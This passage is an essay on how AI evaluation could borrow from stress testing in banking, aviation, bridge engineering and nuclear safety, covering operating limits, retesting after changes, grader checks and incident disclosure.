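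Judge also explains why the first regulatory stress tests, in early 2009, were so rigorous. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, some of which it could use to rescue any bank that couldn't raise enough money itself. Regulators could therefore risk exposing weak banks. Similarly, a developer has more reason to test severely if it can keep the old model in service when the new one fails than if it has promised customers a new model by a fixed date and has nothing else to offer them.

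Stress tests can still be useless if nobody acts on the results. Van Loo argues that such exercises have too often failed to improve readiness for the crises that followed. For example, months before Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans, American agencies rehearsed their response to a hurricane striking the city.

### Should AI borrow the strict model?

Supporters of stricter AI testing point to the record of testing in other fields. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that evaluation made them safer because it tracked real-world risks, and that these risks are cheaper to reduce when found before release. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2023) urges AI developers to learn from flight testing and recommends different standards for different uses, with far more scrutiny for a medical or military system that makes life-or-death decisions than for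 one that picks a recipe. VCDNP's *Past Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025) calls for new methods of testing and certifying AI, because nuclear operators urgently need grounds for trusting it in critical settings.

Microsoft's case against copying the strict model rests largely on genome editing and nanoscience. Experts in both fields find it hard to set a limit on risk in the abstract, but they can assess the risks of a particular application much better. They also warned that early decisions about testing are hard to undo. Microsoft sells AI products and would benefit from flexible rules, but its argument fits general-purpose models, which have no single product to assess.

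The two views conflict less if the strict approach applies to products with a narrow purpose. A tool that calculates doses for one clinic has known users and a small range of questions, and experts can check its answers. Its developer can set a limit, test against it and withhold the tool if it fails. No developer can do this for everything that people might do with a general-purpose model, however strict the regulator. Strict testing can still be needed when a use is hard to define. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent needs a demanding test before release, even if nobody can say how often people will ask for such help.

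### Limits, retests and incident reports

The certificate that approves a type of aircraft covers its operating limitations as well as its design, under the American rule that ARSA reproduces. Bridges can have limits on their use too. Belykh and colleagues report that instruments on Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge recorded swaying as crowds returned from a balloon festival. The trust that runs the bridge now closes it at peak times during the festival. Limits also have drawbacks, and Taylor reports that the Millennium Bridge's owner refused to restrict numbers even while waiting for a repair.

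Developers can state limits for AI systems as well, but users can still ask a chatbot about a rash when a notice says it isn't for medical advice. To enforce the limit, the developer has to block such requests, restrict who can use the product or remove a tool. Blocking needs its own tests, because a filter may miss some medical questions and block harmless questions.

Retesting after a change transfers more easily to AI. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2005), which covers the approval of aircraft designs, distinguishes major from minor changes. Power Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Has Entered the Nuclear Industry* reports that nuclear plants need extensive testing, documentation and approval for any modification. An AI developer, though, can't judge how serious a change is from its size. Anthropic's word limits for Claude were a small addition to its instructions, but they lowered its score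 on one evaluation. Small changes therefore need a broad set of automated tests, which are cheap enough to run every time.

Developers could also copy how the nuclear industry checks its inspectors. EPRI Journal describes a laboratory in Charlotte, North Carolina, where for more than three decades inspectors have had to prove in practice that their methods work, including ultrasound for finding cracks. A developer can similarly check the graders that label a model's replies by mixing in replies with known failures and counting how many the graders catch.

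The Millennium Bridge is also a good argument for reporting incidents. Auckland Harbour Bridge had swayed under a crowd of demonstrators in 1975, and Belykh and colleagues found a German case from 1972. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith write that few of these cases reached a wide audience, so practising bridge engineers didn't know about the problem. After the Millennium Bridge swayed, they wanted engineers to share what they had learned and to add a check for such swaying to standard design procedures.

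AI developers could do the same by publishing the conditions of each serious failure, so that other companies can test for it. But a published prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may work for anyone who reads it, whereas describing a dangerous crowd on a bridge doesn't help anyone assemble one. Cybersecurity has a practice for this called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a weakness reports it privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing the details.
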